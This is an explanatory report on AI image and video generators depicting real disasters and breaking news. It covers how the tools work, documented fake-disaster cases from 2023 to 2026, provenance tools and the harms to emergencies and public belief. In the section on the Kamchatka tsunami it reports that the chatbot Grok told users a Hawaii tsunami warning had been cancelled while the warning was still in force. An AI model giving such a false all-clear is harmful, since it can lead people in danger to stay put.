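# Norms for AI image and video generators depicting real tragedies and breaking news

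## What is a synthetic picture of a real event?

A synthetic image is a picture made wholly or largely by a generative model, without a camera recording the scene. A synthetic video is the moving equivalent. Generators, the programs that make them, became consumer products in the early 2020s. People now make more than 3 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools alone, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026). Presumably very few of these concern the news, but some generated pictures show real floods, epidemics, shootings and wars as they are happening, or the people killed in them. Journalists, regulators and bereaved families have reason to care how these pictures are made and what viewers take them for.

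Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *Seeing Is No Longer Believing*, their review of the image generators available up to 1 October 2026, that people trust photographs as evidence because they associate them with a lens and a place. Staging, retouching and false captions weakened that association long before AI. Generators weaken it further because a user can make a picture from a sentence, without starting from a photograph.

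### How a generator makes a scene

Most image generators are diffusion models. Training software adds random noise in stages to a very large number of captioned pictures until only static remains, and adjusts a neural network until it can reverse the process. To make a new picture, the network starts from static and removes a little noise at a time, while the user's text steers each step towards the kind of picture that had similar captions in training. Qwen-Image 2.1, from the Chinese company Alibaba, takes 40 steps by default and its Turbo version takes 8, according to gen-ai.news' *Alibaba Qwen Releases Qwen-Image-2.1-Turbo, an 8-Step 7B Image Model* (2026).

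This procedure involves no observation of the place depicted. A request for a flooded high street produces brown water, half-sunk cars and reflections because photographs of floods contain them, whether or not that street is flooded.

An image-to-video model takes a photograph and some text and generates the seconds that supposedly followed. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, built a test collection this way. They cut 1,830 short clips from real footage of disasters, wars, accidents and other public events, took the first frame of each, had a language model describe the clip, and gave the frame and description to nine video generators. The resulting 16,056 clips open on a real moment and continue into something nobody filmed. In one pair of real and generated clips, a rocket stands on its launch pad. The generated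 clip keeps much of the real clip's layout, lighting and camera look, and only the motion is new.

Anyone who compares the opening frame of such a clip with news photographs will find a real match, which makes the rest of the clip easier to believe. Reviewers in the same study recognised 52.9% of the clips from the five closed commercial generators as generated, but only 40.7% of those from Seedance 2.0, one of the five. All five reviewers mistook 633 of the generated clips for real footage.

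An image generator working from a text prompt alone tends to produce a generic street. With search grounding, it can depict a particular street by retrieving material from the web and using it in the picture. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* page, which covers the model better known as Nano Banana 2, lists both text and image search results among the inputs. *Build with Nano Banana 2, our best image generation and editing model* (Fortin and Alessio, 2026) demonstrates the function with an app that makes photorealistic window views of places around the world from image search and live weather data. The same function could supply an accurate church tower and sky for a picture of a flood that never happened. Wu and colleagues note more generally that accurate background detail can make a false claim harder to spot.

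Image generators sometimes add realistic details that the prompt did not request. Chomnalez and Rubinson (2025) report in *Google's New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader* that NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, tested Google's Nano Banana Pro with 30 such claims and got an image for every one. In three cases, the generator added credible details that were not in the prompt. When asked for a broadcast by the American news channel MSNBC, it showed Nicolle Wallace, one of the channel's real anchors. When a prompt mentioned the head of a restaurant chain without naming her, the image included her actual name. The claims concerned politics, health and brands, so they are only indirect evidence about disasters, but the way the generator adds details does not depend on the subject.

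The other source of true detail is reference pictures, which are photographs of a place or person that the user uploads and asks to have placed in a new scene. Nano Banana Pro can blend up to fourteen images and keep up to five people recognisable, according to Fortin and Raisinghani in *Build with Nano Banana Pro, our Gemini 3 Pro Image model*. One user can therefore make several views of the same invented flood, with the same shopfront and the same stranded woman in each. Agreement between these views proves very little because they all come from one set of uploads, though people ordinarily treat two angles on an event as independent evidence.

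### What the products of late 2026 can do

Wu and colleagues compiled the makers' descriptions of their products as of October 2026. Four of those products cover most of the issues relevant to pictures of real events.

| Generator | How people get it | Documented features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2.5 (OpenAI) | ChatGPT, and an interface for developers | Follows instructions closely, renders text in many languages, edits one picture over many turns |
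| Nano Banana Pro (Google) | Google's services, and other companies' products | Fourteen reference images, five consistent people, search grounding, very high resolution |
| Nano Banana 2 (Google) | As above | Faster output, consistent subjects and objects, image-search grounding |
| Qwen-Image 2.1 (Alibaba) | Anyone can download it | Ten reference images, edits to chosen regions, runs on the user's own machine |

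The makers advertise these features but did not measure them on a common test. Still, the trend toward more realistic, easily edited images is clear enough. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* lists, among the new problems, that greater realism could, without safeguards, allow more convincing deepfakes of "real people, places or events". Repeated editing matters as much as realism, because a user who notices a garbled street sign or a sixth finger can now ask the generator to fix that detail and leave the rest of the image unchanged.

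Making a synthetic picture takes little money or time. A 1,024-by-1,024-pixel image from Nano Banana 2 costs developers about 7 US cents, according to *Nano Banana 2 Ups Performance/Price*. Qwen-Image 2.1 costs only hardware and electricity to run, and it makes a picture in under 30 seconds on a gaming graphics card, according to Martindale (2026) in *Alibaba claims new Qwen Image 2.1 AI model beats Google Nano Banana*.

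Qwen-Image is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its files and run it without the maker's filters or account rules. Qwen, the Alibaba team behind it, publishes the Turbo version under a research licence, but a licence does not block prompts. OpenAI has discontinued its video generator, Sora. The closed generators in the crisis-footage study included Kling, Runway, Hailuo and Seedance.

### Four questions that sort any such picture

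The phrase "AI picture of a disaster" covers a newspaper cartoon, a planner's visualisation and a hoax. Four questions separate them:

1. Did the event happen?
2. Are real people identifiable?
3. Is the style realistic?
4. Is it presented as a record?

Suppose someone asks an image generator for a phone-style photo of Church Street in Tewkesbury under a metre of brown water, with a woman on the roof of a car. Tewkesbury is an English town where the River Severn meets the Avon, and it floods.

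A real event may have happened only in part, or differently from how a synthetic picture shows it. When someone asks for a picture of a flood on Church Street, the town may be dry, or the river may have risen that morning but never reached the street, or reached it and stopped at the kerb. NPR's *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (2026) reports a similar case from early in the war between Iran and the US and Israel, when fake satellite images of a damaged American base in Bahrain circulated in Iranian media. Real satellite images later showed that the base was damaged, but not in the way the fake showed. In the first hour of an emergency, the person typing the request may not know what has happened.

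A synthetic picture of a real event may or may not show identifiable people. If the woman on the car is generated from the text alone, she is not a real person, though she may resemble one by chance. If the user uploads a photograph of a neighbour, the picture shows that neighbour. If the photograph is of a resident who drowned, the picture shows an identifiable victim, meaning a real person harmed in the event, alive or dead, whom viewers could recognise. Viewers may not need to see a face to recognise someone. In a small town, a number plate or the name over a shop may be enough.

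The question about style is the easiest to answer because viewers can see the style in the picture. A user who writes "phone photo" is explicitly asking for realism. Viewers can see at a glance that a watercolour of the same street, or a map with the water in blue, is not a photograph.

Presentation is harder to judge because it lies outside the picture. An image captioned "what a one-metre flood would look like" on the town council's planning page is an illustration, but the same file captioned "Church Street right now" in a local Facebook group is a false report. How an image is presented can also change after it is published, since anyone can copy the council's image without its caption.

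In July 2026, Google added Nano Banana 2 to Google Earth, its online atlas of satellite imagery. TechCentral.ie's *Google disables AI tool for Google Earth after 24 hours* (2026) describes how users could type what they wanted to see and get a lifelike scene that drew on real satellite, 3D and aerial data. NPR easily made an image of a flooded US Capitol. Google pointed out that the generated images carried watermarks and never appeared in the main Google Earth view for others to see, according to Axios' *Google yanks satellite image editor after deepfake outcry* (2026). These measures didn't solve the problem, because users posted screenshots of the images. Google withdrew the tool a day after launching it.

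When someone makes a request, a generator has the name of the town, the style and any uploaded face to work with. It does not have the eventual caption, so whoever writes its rules has to guess how people will present the result.

The four answers do not add up to a score. A photorealistic picture of a flood that never happened, with nobody recognisable in it, is harmless on the planning page but a false alarm in the Facebook group. If the woman in the picture has the face of the resident who drowned, even the honest caption does not settle whether the picture is acceptable, because her family may object even though nobody has deceived them.

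### The file, the event and the caption

Arguments about doubtful pictures often confuse how a picture was made with whether the event happened and whether the caption is true. Almost any combination of these is possible. If someone posts a real photograph of Tewkesbury's July 2007 flood as today's news, the caption is false even though the flood happened. An artist can also reconstruct that flood with a generator and caption the image truthfully as a reconstruction.

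In a case from Chongqing, China, someone published a video of a bridge collapse that had not happened, with a label that accurately identified it as AI-generated. Wu and colleagues cite Chinese reports that the authorities still detained the publisher for the false emergency claim.

Many of this field's terms describe only the file. Provenance is information about how a file was made and edited. Content Credentials are signed records of that history attached to the file. They follow C2PA, an industry standard named after the coalition that develops it and used by both camera makers and AI developers. An invisible watermark is a signal hidden in the image or video itself that a matching tool can read to identify the generator. The main example is Google DeepMind's SynthID, which OpenAI now also uses. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance* explains that the two methods complement each other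 because Content Credentials hold more information, while a watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot.

An AI label is a visible notice that someone used AI to make or alter the content. A detector is software that uses the content itself, without a hidden signal, to estimate whether a picture or clip is synthetic. All of these tools fail under some conditions, and even a perfect one would not verify the event or the caption.

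A provenance signal shows less than people tend to assume, even about the file itself. OpenAI tells users of its checking tool that a positive result means an OpenAI tool probably processed the content, but does not by itself show whether the tool generated the picture or edited one that the user uploaded. A Tewkesbury resident who brightens a real photograph of the flood in ChatGPT could get a file that gives the same result as a wholly invented picture. A negative result shows even less, because the picture may come from a camera, from another company's generator, or from OpenAI's generator with the signal since lost.

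Once everyone knows that convincing fakes exist, people can more easily dismiss true evidence as fake, an effect researchers call the liar's dividend. Jake Godin, of the investigative group Bellingcat, raised this worry about the Google Earth tool, telling NPR that governments would become more likely to dismiss real satellite images. His prediction is informed by his investigative work, but nobody has measured the effect for satellite images.

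### Who can act

A picture can pass through five parties between the request and the viewer. The model maker builds the generator, sets its usage rules, and can refuse a request or block a result. OpenAI, for example, says it checks the text of a request before generation, any images the user supplies, and the finished picture before the user sees it.

The product that embeds the model may belong to another company, as when Adobe and Figma built Nano Banana Pro into their design software, or to another part of the same company, as with Google Earth. The product's designers know what people use it for, which the model maker may not. Henk van Ess, the open-source researcher who first wrote about the dangers of the Google Earth tool, objected that Google was producing fakes inside a product people use to check pictures. A poster-making app would not have drawn that objection. An open-weight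 model can be used without the involvement of either the model maker or a product designer, and whoever runs it decides what to filter, if anything.

A platform such as Facebook or TikTok can see the caption as well as the picture, and how fast the post is spreading. It can add a label, attach a correction or slow the post's spread. A publisher, such as a newspaper, broadcaster or charity, chooses a picture and publishes it under its own name, and usually has time to call someone in Tewkesbury to check it first. The person who posts the picture writes the caption. If they also made the picture, they are the only one of the five who knows both where it came from and what they want people to believe about it.

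## Which synthetic pictures of real disasters have been documented?

Most of what is known about synthetic disaster pictures comes from fact-checks, short articles in which journalists trace a viral post and check whether its picture shows what the caption says. The best-documented cases run from May 2023 to December 2026. The early ones involve a single image or a small set. By 2026, fake videos and fake before-and-after views could appear within a day of a large disaster, mixed with real footage of that disaster and of other events.

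### 2023: the Pentagon and Hurricane Idalia

On the morning of 22 May 2023, users of Twitter (now X) shared an image of black smoke beside a large white building and said it showed an explosion near the Pentagon, the headquarters of the US Department of Defense. There had been no explosion. The image first appeared on a Facebook account that also posted QAnon conspiracy material, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How a fake AI photo of a Pentagon blast went viral* (2023). *How verified accounts helped make fake images of a Pentagon explosion* (Saliba, 2023) traces one tweet of it to about 8:42 a.m. The account behind that tweet called itself a news organisation and had Twitter's blue check mark, which by then was for sale. RT, the Russian state network, repeated the claim to more than three million followers. The finance site ZeroHedge and an account called Bloomberg Feed, which had no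 connection with Bloomberg News, also repeated it.

Just after 10 a.m. the S&P 500, an index of large US companies' shares, fell by about 0.3%. It recovered as word of the hoax spread, and the dip lasted ten minutes according to The Star's *Fake image of a Pentagon explosion briefly goes viral* (2023). Shares can move that much on an ordinary morning, but Marcelo (2023) reports in *FACT FOCUS* that gold and US government bonds briefly rose, as they tend to when investors are frightened. This is better evidence that the image was responsible.

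Nick Waters of Bellingcat noticed that a fence in the picture blended into the crowd barriers, and that nobody else had posted a photograph or an eyewitness account. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Marcelo that the windows did not match photographs of the Pentagon. A generator with search grounding might not make that mistake today. The county fire department then announced that nothing had happened. RT and ZeroHedge deleted their posts, Twitter suspended Bloomberg Feed, and Facebook blocked the original. The image's origin remained unclear.

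Hurricane Idalia hit the south-eastern US in late August 2023. A page called Outer Banks Photography posted storm scenes on Facebook and Instagram with the caption "Idalia is here". According to Fox Weather figures reported in PetaPixel's *TV Station Calls Out Fake AI Images of Hurricane Idalia*, the images received 23 million views and 181,000 shares. Hundreds of people complimented the photographer. Fox Weather exposed the images as AI fakes on air, and the page blocked a woman who wrote in a review that every picture on it was AI-generated.

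Outer Banks Photography captioned its AI-generated hurricane pictures as a report of real weather. It mostly posted AI-generated scenery, so its owner may have thought of these pictures as more of the same. They had none of the mangled hands that revealed many generated images in 2023, because storm scenes don't need people in them.

### 2024: Helene and Milton

Hurricane Helene struck in the last week of September 2024 and had killed an estimated 225 people by 9 October. About a week after the storm, an AI-generated picture spread on X of a dark-haired girl in a life jacket, crying in a boat on floodwater and clutching a puppy. Some of the posts got millions of views, according to Michigan Public's *AI-generated images have become a new form of propaganda this election season* (2024). Many who shared it were Republicans criticising the Biden administration's response to the disaster. One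 user with more than 130,000 followers falsely added that the girl had lost her family in the hurricane, The Dispatch reported.

Full Fact's *Image of distressed child holding puppy amid flooding appears AI-generated* (2024) points to a hand with four fingers, visible in uncropped copies, and an unnatural gloss on the skin and life jacket. The most persuasive evidence is that PolitiFact found at least three versions of the scene, with different boats, clothes and markings on the dog.

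X users attached a note to the image saying that it was probably AI-generated. Mike Lee, a US senator from Utah, had shared it and then deleted his post. Amy Kremer, a member of the Republican National Committee, kept hers up and wrote, "I don't know where this photo came from and honestly, it doesn't matter." She argued that the picture represented what people were going through. But her original post had described the picture as seared into her mind, and most of her readers would have taken it for a photograph of a child in trouble, so her argument is less reasonable than it would be for a painting.

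On 10 October 2024, the day after Hurricane Milton made landfall in Florida, the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti used its Telegram channel to post three night-time images of Walt Disney World under water. One showed a dark lake in front of Cinderella Castle. The post had more than 600,000 views by 11 October, and copies elsewhere had millions, according to The Independent's *Fake photos of Disney World flooded during Hurricane Milton spread online*. Hany Farid, a digital forensics researcher, found inconsistent reflections in the water. Disney confirmed that the images were false when it said the resort had "weathered the storm" and was about to reopen.

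Other Russian outlets also ran the images. VOA's *Russian state media uses AI-generated images of Florida's Disney World flooded* reports that a day later only one, Vechernyaya Moskva, had published a correction. RIA's intent is less clear. Its caption attributed the pictures to social media users, which was accurate but incomplete. Experts told PolitiFact that Russian state media were trying to cast doubt on American leadership, but VOA found that those outlets gave the politics of the hurricanes little coverage.

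Swann (2024), in *Photos of Disney World 'destroyed' by Hurricane Milton originated as satire*, traced a second set of Disney pictures to Mouse Trap News, a website that publishes spoof stories about Disney. Facebook and Instagram users reposted the pictures without the satirical context. According to Lead Stories (2024), a US fact-checking site, the detection service TrueMedia judged that the pictures probably came from Midjourney, a commercial image generator.

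### 2025: Melissa

AI-generated fakes of Hurricane Melissa were circulating in October 2025 while the storm was still approaching Jamaica. Many of the clips still had the logo of Sora, the video generator OpenAI had launched on 30 September. The Weather Network's *Fake AI storm images overwhelm feeds, burying real Hurricane Melissa updates* describes scenes of flooding and destruction that did not match reports from the ground, and a convincing aerial view that people shared repeatedly. Other clips showed people swimming and playing in the street as the Category 5 hurricane approached.

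TikTok removed at least two dozen videos, and many of the others stayed up with AI labels or notes from users. Jamaica's information minister, Dana Morris Dixon, asked people to rely on official channels. Some viewers began to doubt a genuine video from the US Air Force's "Hurricane Hunters", who fly into storms to measure them. There is good evidence that the clips were numerous, but much weaker evidence of how many Jamaicans saw them, because The Weather Network gives no view counts.

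### Venezuela and Nepal, 2026

Two earthquakes hit northern Venezuela on 24 June 2026 and killed more than 5,000 people. Two days later the Spanish broadcaster RTVE published a survey of AI fakes about them by Navarro Sorolla (2026), in *La IA para desinformar sobre los terremotos en Venezuela*, which covers false building collapses and recreated victims. More followed over the next three weeks:

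- a hotel that had partly collapsed, which its representatives denied, as Sanchez Bustamante (2026), in *Es falsa la imagen que muestra el supuesto derrumbe parcial*, reports;
- two women embracing on a stretcher, which Rigall (2026), in *Esta foto de mujeres rescatadas en los terremotos de Venezuela*, checked after members of the public asked about it;
- a baby saved after 12 days under the rubble, from Colos (2026), in *Es falsa la imagen de un bebé rescatado tras 12 días*;
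- a mother who had kept three children alive for 11 days on breast milk, from Colos (2026), in *Es falsa la imagen de una madre*.

The subjects of the pictures seem to have changed with what people were hoping or afraid to hear, from damage in the first days to survivors later. Five articles are too few to establish a pattern, but anyone who wants attention has an obvious reason to match their pictures to the news.

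The flash floods of 26 August 2026 on the border between Nepal and Tibet are the best-documented case so far because several fact-checkers worked on them at once. Borkotoky (2026) reports in *How To Tell If A Disaster Video Is AI-Generated Or Fake* that a mass of debris reached the valley floor at about 8.30 a.m. and that the first video with a false location was online by lunchtime. By the end of August, the floods had killed at least 616 people, and close to 2,000 were missing.

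In *Fake flood footage inundates social media after Nepal disaster*, Nicholas reviewed what people had posted by the day after the flood. The most copied fake, republished by dozens of accounts, was a before-and-after pair showing a town and its ruins. OpenAI's checking tool found a watermark in both halves, as Lead Stories also reported, so even the peaceful "before" picture was synthetic. A YouTube video opened with the same pair, then showed generated footage of bridges collapsing. An X post showed tourists and rescue workers watching a torrent while helicopters flew overhead. On the day of the flood, another X user posted a video of a village street being torn apart, and Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) found visual glitches typical of AI in it.

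Some of the AI clips were older than the flood. One showed a bomb falling on a dam, and social media users claimed it showed the cause of the disaster, which was actually a glacier collapse. The clip dated from May 2026, and early copies had an AI watermark, according to SBS's *Nepal-Tibet floods* (2026). Another clip, of an elephant pulling a drowning man to safety, had been online since 9 August and had already been shared as a scene from floods in Assam, India.

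Nearly three weeks later, a Facebook account with more than a million followers posted an AI-generated picture of a house in Nuwakot, Nepal, that had stayed standing while the flood swept through the valley. Full Fact's *Fake image of Nepal house goes viral* (2026) found that a very similar house had survived and that video of it existed. Siwei Lyu, a digital forensics expert at the University at Buffalo, called the viral picture a "synthetic re-rendering".

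### September to December 2026

In most of the autumn's cases, a clip had an AI label in one place but lost it when it was shared with a larger audience. On 30 November an X account posted a video of floodwater in downtown San Francisco. The same video had appeared on TikTok with an AI label, and Lead Stories' *Fact Check* of 1 December 2026 found no news reports of flooding there. A week earlier, Lead Stories had checked a Threads clip of huge waves coming ashore at Gordon's Bay in South Africa. An earlier copy on TikTok had an AI label.

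Other synthetic pictures were also reused. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* of 30 September 2026 examined a supposed view of the eye of Hurricane Polo through an aircraft window, which had first appeared on 26 October 2025 on an Instagram account that described itself as AI-generated. On 8 October, Lead Stories reported that a scene of a ship vanishing under a gigantic wave had been online with AI labels since at least March before an X user posted it as real.

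People can repost these clips without meaning to deceive anyone. A labelled copy of the San Francisco video exists on TikTok, but someone who sees the video on X has no reason to suspect that. The person who made it may have been entirely open about its being synthetic.

The best-documented image of invented victims that autumn came from the riots in Paris on 17 October. It showed an elderly couple in their underwear near masked rioters, with the claim that the rioters had robbed them and made them undress. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* of 19 October 2026 established that the picture was AI-generated but described the robbery itself as unconfirmed. Theodosiou's *Image of elderly couple robbed during Paris protests is AI-generated* (2026) reached the same conclusion about the picture nine days later.

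Thai PBS Verify's *โพสต์แชร์คลิปน้ำท่วมสถานีรถไฟฟ้า* (2026) examined clips of flooded train stations linked to New York's Thanksgiving storm in late November. It confirmed that the storm had flooded parts of the city. Detectors rated some of the clips as probably AI-generated, and the report traced others to social media accounts but could not tie them to the storm.

### What people invent

**Invented destruction** is the most common type in these cases, and includes the Pentagon blast, Disney World, the Venezuelan hotel and the San Francisco flood. The maker of such a picture usually has to name a place, where a fire department, press office or manager can deny the story. This discredited the Pentagon and Disney fakes within a day or so, at least for people who saw the denials.

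**Invented victims**, such as the girl with the puppy and the couple in Paris, are harder to refute because they don't exist, so no press office can issue a denial on their behalf. Fact-checkers have to rely on flaws in the image, detectors, or contradictions between versions, and better generators leave fewer flaws.

**Invented rescues** include the Venezuelan baby and the elephant in Nepal. *Fake news about quake victims gives Venezuelans false hope* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP published by BSS, suggests that such stories can do harm, even though their good news makes them look like the most innocent type. A month after the earthquakes, a false claim that three people had been found alive at a housing complex in La Guaira sent relatives of the missing rushing to the site. AFP doesn't mention any AI-generated picture, so this is evidence about false rescue stories in general,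 though a convincing picture would probably not have made the claim less effective.

**False warnings** concern events that are supposedly imminent or just beginning. Lead Stories' *Prebunk* of 18 September 2026 collected AI-made videos that announced alarming weather for a single US state. Two days earlier, Lead Stories had found similar posts with AI-made maps and claims of tremors across various states. The absence of news reports is good evidence against a hotel collapse but much weaker evidence against a storm due tomorrow. The Melissa clips of carefree swimmers instead made a real danger look mild.

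The house in Nuwakot fits none of these types. The flood and the survival were real, and only the picture was false.

### Old footage with a new caption

People were passing off old disaster footage as new long before they could generate fake footage, and they still do. After an earthquake in Indonesia on 15 August 2026, users shared a video of young people in a room as the shaking began. Full Fact's *Old videos of 2025 Philippines earthquake shared* (2026) identified it as footage from the Philippines the year before. A Facebook user took a video of a 2021 landslide that killed 27 people in Atami, Japan, flipped it left to right and presented it as footage of the Nepal floods. It got more than 360,000 views. Another clip came from the mudslide at Dharali, India, in August 2025.

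Reused footage may well be a larger problem than synthetic pictures. Borkotoky drew on a fact-checking network's checks of that season's floods and concluded that the fakes were "not all, or even mostly, machine-made". Some were staged, including a video of supposed flood victims' bodies in Assam, which an Instagram creator had made and uploaded with a laughing emoji more than two weeks before the flooding began. Paula Dootson of the Queensland University of Technology told SBS that mislabelled content is the most common type of misleading visual that emergency agencies deal with. Neither published a count, but both have seen many cases and nothing in the record contradicts them.

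Dootson also suggested that old footage might do well now because platforms put AI labels on some synthetic clips but not on clips from past events, which makes the old clips seem more authentic. AI detectors don't help either, because a camera recorded the old footage.

A reverse image search, which looks for earlier copies of a picture, can often find the original of recycled footage. Nicholas found the Atami landslide this way even though somebody had flipped it. A newly generated image has no earlier copy to find. It can also put a particular landmark in a scene for which no real footage exists, such as Cinderella Castle under water. People now recycle old AI clips as well as old news footage. The Polo, dam and elephant clips all had earlier copies with dates that ruled out the stories told about them.

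### What a list of cases cannot show

These cases establish that particular false pictures circulated, but they give very little indication of how common such pictures are. Wu and colleagues note more generally that an incident report verifies an episode but does not measure how often such episodes happen.

Part of the reason is how cases reach fact-checkers. Rigall's article on the two Venezuelan women began with a question from the public. Swann's article on Disney World covered posts that Meta's programme against false news had flagged. Both routes favour pictures that are already popular and already doubted by somebody. A fake that fools everyone who sees it will never be fact-checked. Such fakes are quite possible, since all five reviewers in the study by Liang and colleagues took 633 generated clips for real footage. Small local fakes will also be missing, because few people see them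 and there may be no fact-checker who speaks the language.

For the same reason, the larger number of cases in 2026 does not measure growth in the number of fakes. There are probably more of them, but fact-checkers have also become quicker to look for AI and have better tools for detecting it.

The audience figures are not comparable either. Fox Weather's 23 million covers a whole set of Idalia images, RIA's 600,000 is for a single Telegram post, and the "millions" for Helene covers several separate posts on X. None of these figures shows how many people believed the images. Some of the people who saw the Helene posts presumably also saw the note saying the picture was fake, and Kremer's reply suggests that others knew it was fake and did not mind.

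Fact-checks seldom identify the generator. Nobody named one for the Pentagon image or the girl with the puppy. Detectors attributed the satirical Disney pictures to Midjourney and the ship, whose creator remains unknown, to ByteDance's Seedance 2, but these attributions are guesses. More reliable identifications come from marks that companies add to their generators' output, such as the Sora logo on the Melissa clips and OpenAI's watermark in the Nepal pair. A tally of generators based on fact-checks would therefore overcount the companies that add marks and miss open-weight models almost entirely.

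Databases that compile these reports have the same gaps and sometimes add errors. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents with machine-written summaries. Its entry on the Pentagon image is titled *AI-Generated Fake Pentagon Explosion Image Triggers Stock Market Crash* (2023), although the market fell only 0.3% and the fall lasted ten minutes. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 817*, on Helene, links to eight press reports, but they cover the same few pictures. The entry is more cautious than the OECD's and qualifies nearly every claim with "purportedly" or "reportedly", including the claim that the images hindered the disaster response.

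## What harm do they do during an emergency and to public belief?

A false picture causes harm in an emergency only if someone sees it, believes it, is able to act on it, and does. Fact-checkers can usually document that people saw it from the view count and, less reliably, that people believed it from the comments. Evidence that anyone acted on it is rare.

### The Kamchatka tsunami

On 29 July 2025, a magnitude 8.8 earthquake off Russia's Kamchatka peninsula set off tsunami alerts around the Pacific. Beaty's *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here's how to fix that* (2025) reports that AI-generated clips of enormous waves, some apparently filmed through aeroplane windows, were spreading on social media within minutes. One clip of waves nearing a Japanese coast got more than 39 million views. The highest wave recorded in Japan was 1.3 metres, according to Digital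 Watch's *AI-generated video misleads as tsunami footage in Japan*. A Facebook user in Papua New Guinea got more than 11 million views for a video made up entirely of synthetic clips, according to AAP FactCheck's *PNG social media account sharing fake tsunami footage made with AI*. Full Fact's *Footage showing tsunami engulfing Russian towns is AI-generated* (2025) examines a compilation of ten clips, at least four of which had been online before the tsunami.

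Clips like these could lead someone who lives safely uphill to flee, adding traffic to a road that people on the shore need to escape. Someone on the shore might decide that the danger has passed because the sea looks ordinary next to the towering wave in the clip, although a far smaller tsunami can kill.

That same evening, Grok, the chatbot built into X, gave some users a false all-clear. The Star's *US tech companies skewered over false tsunami information* (2025) reports that the authorities issued Hawaii's tsunami warning at 2.43 p.m. Grok told users that the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center had cancelled it at 3.23 p.m. and that Hawaii was safe. The warning stayed in force until after 10.30 p.m., and the waves arrived during the evening. Four minutes after the false answer, Grok correctly told another user that evacuations were under way. Other people complained of wrong safety information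 in Google's AI-written search summaries. These errors were in text, so they are not evidence about pictures, but a false all-clear is probably more dangerous than a picture of an exaggerated wave because it gives people on the shore a reason to stay.

The Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2025), which works on tsunami preparedness in northern California, found that some people who should have evacuated did not, and that many who were never in danger did. Straight Arrow News' *Officials, experts grapple with how to improve tsunami warning issues in July* describes gridlock in Hawaii. There is no good evidence that a clip or a chatbot's answer, including Grok's, changed anyone's decision, and a genuine warning to a large population can produce the same behaviour. The tsunami did no major damage in Hawaii, so anyone who did stay on the shore there because of Grok escaped harm.

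Emergency services can also act on false information. Control rooms read social media to find trapped people, and a convincing fake picture of a named street could draw a boat crew away from a real rescue. *CrisisFake* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-written disaster posts, cites earlier research that links disaster misinformation to overloaded emergency services and misallocated resources. That research covers misinformation in general, so it supports the idea that synthetic pictures could cause these problems but doesn't show that one ever has.

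The best evidence that people act on a synthetic picture is still the ten-minute dip in share prices that followed the 2023 Pentagon image. Traders had money at stake and could sell within seconds, unlike most people who see a picture of a flood.

### Real warnings crowded out

A false picture can do harm even if it persuades nobody, by displacing useful information. Emergency agencies publish in the same feeds as everybody else, and people scroll through only so many posts. AccuWeather's *Helene Hoaxes* warned in 2024 that sharing AI storm photos may reduce the reach of potentially life-saving information from news and relief organisations. Corrections can also fail to reach people who saw the false post. Beaty notes that engagement with a viral post can halve in under two hours, before most fact-checks appear.

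The argument is plausible, but nobody has measured the effect for synthetic disaster pictures. To measure it, researchers would need to know what people would have seen instead of the fake, and the platforms hold that data. Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, complain that the major platforms restrict researchers' access to even basic audience figures.

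The fake weather alerts of September 2026 could gradually weaken trust in real ones. Lead Stories found that their makers followed a formula, swapping in the name of each state and its main cities, and never gave a date for the storm. One map of Indiana, which is hundreds of miles from the sea, showed what looked like a hurricane. Because the alerts are undated, they can still seem current when a feed shows them again weeks or months later. Someone who has seen several of them has a sensible reason to ignore the next alert, which may be real. It is not known how many people have started ignoring alerts for this reason.

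### Invented victims and real donations

A fraudulent appeal needs a victim people will pity and a payment link. An image generator produces a picture of such a victim in seconds, with no risk that a real family will recognise it and complain. Generated images can evoke that pity. Full Fact recorded that one person who shared the Helene picture of the girl with the puppy wrote "My heart hurts".

There is much less evidence of the payments. AccuWeather reports that a news anchor in Oklahoma begged Facebook followers to stop sharing AI images of Hurricane Helene because some were linked to illegitimate fundraising sites, but it doesn't name a site, a donor who lost money or an amount. It also says that pages that earn money from shares seldom give any to charity, even when they say they do. This is dishonest, but it takes up followers' attention without taking their money.

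AI fakes do draw people into other frauds. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues describe a fake article about the arrest of Martin Lewis, a British financial expert, which promoted a cryptocurrency platform. Some readers' comments suggested that they meant to use the platform. A fake disaster appeal would be easier to run in one respect, because donors, unlike investors, do not eventually ask for their money back. Someone who sends £20 to a girl who does not exist may never discover the fraud, so the shortage of known cases is only weak evidence that such fraud is rare.

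### Denial of real suffering

In early November 2026, heavy rain flooded thousands of tents in Gaza, and a sand dune collapsed onto one of them, killing three children and their pregnant mother. On 14 November, an Israel-based Facebook account posted a synthetic image, with an AI label on the post, of camera crews around children in a pool of muddy water, as though the press were staging the floods. Two days later, another Facebook post presented the image as a reason not to listen to the mainstream media and added, "It's been verified as genuine and not AI." In *AI image attempts to cast doubt on Gaza flooding hardship*, Driver found an OpenAI watermark in the image. One camera's screen also showed a different scene from the one in front of its lens.

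Besides making people believe in events that never happened, synthetic images can make them doubt real ones. A viewer who accepts a fake image of a film crew appearing to stage a real flood has a reason to reject every photograph of that flood without looking at any of them. The effect of the film-crew image is hard to judge, because Driver gives no view count and the people who shared it may already have distrusted reporting from Gaza. There is better evidence from the December 2025 mass shooting at Bondi Beach in Sydney, after which a synthetic image appeared to show an injured man having fake blood applied. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues found replies that accused him of staging his injuries, along with antisemitic abuse and threats.

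People can also deny a real disaster without making a picture, by calling real photographs fake. After flash floods hit Valencia, Spain, in late October 2024, X users dismissed a photograph of cars piled up in a street as AI-generated. Charles Arthur, a British technology writer, checked it for Social Warming's *How AI slop undermines our understanding of reality*. A sign in the photograph read "Pub Darkness Metal Bar", so he looked up the bar's address in the town of Sedaví and matched the buildings one by one against Apple Maps' street-level view. The fact-checker Snopes had also rated a photograph of piled-up cars authentic on 31 October, according to the database CIMPLE Explorer.

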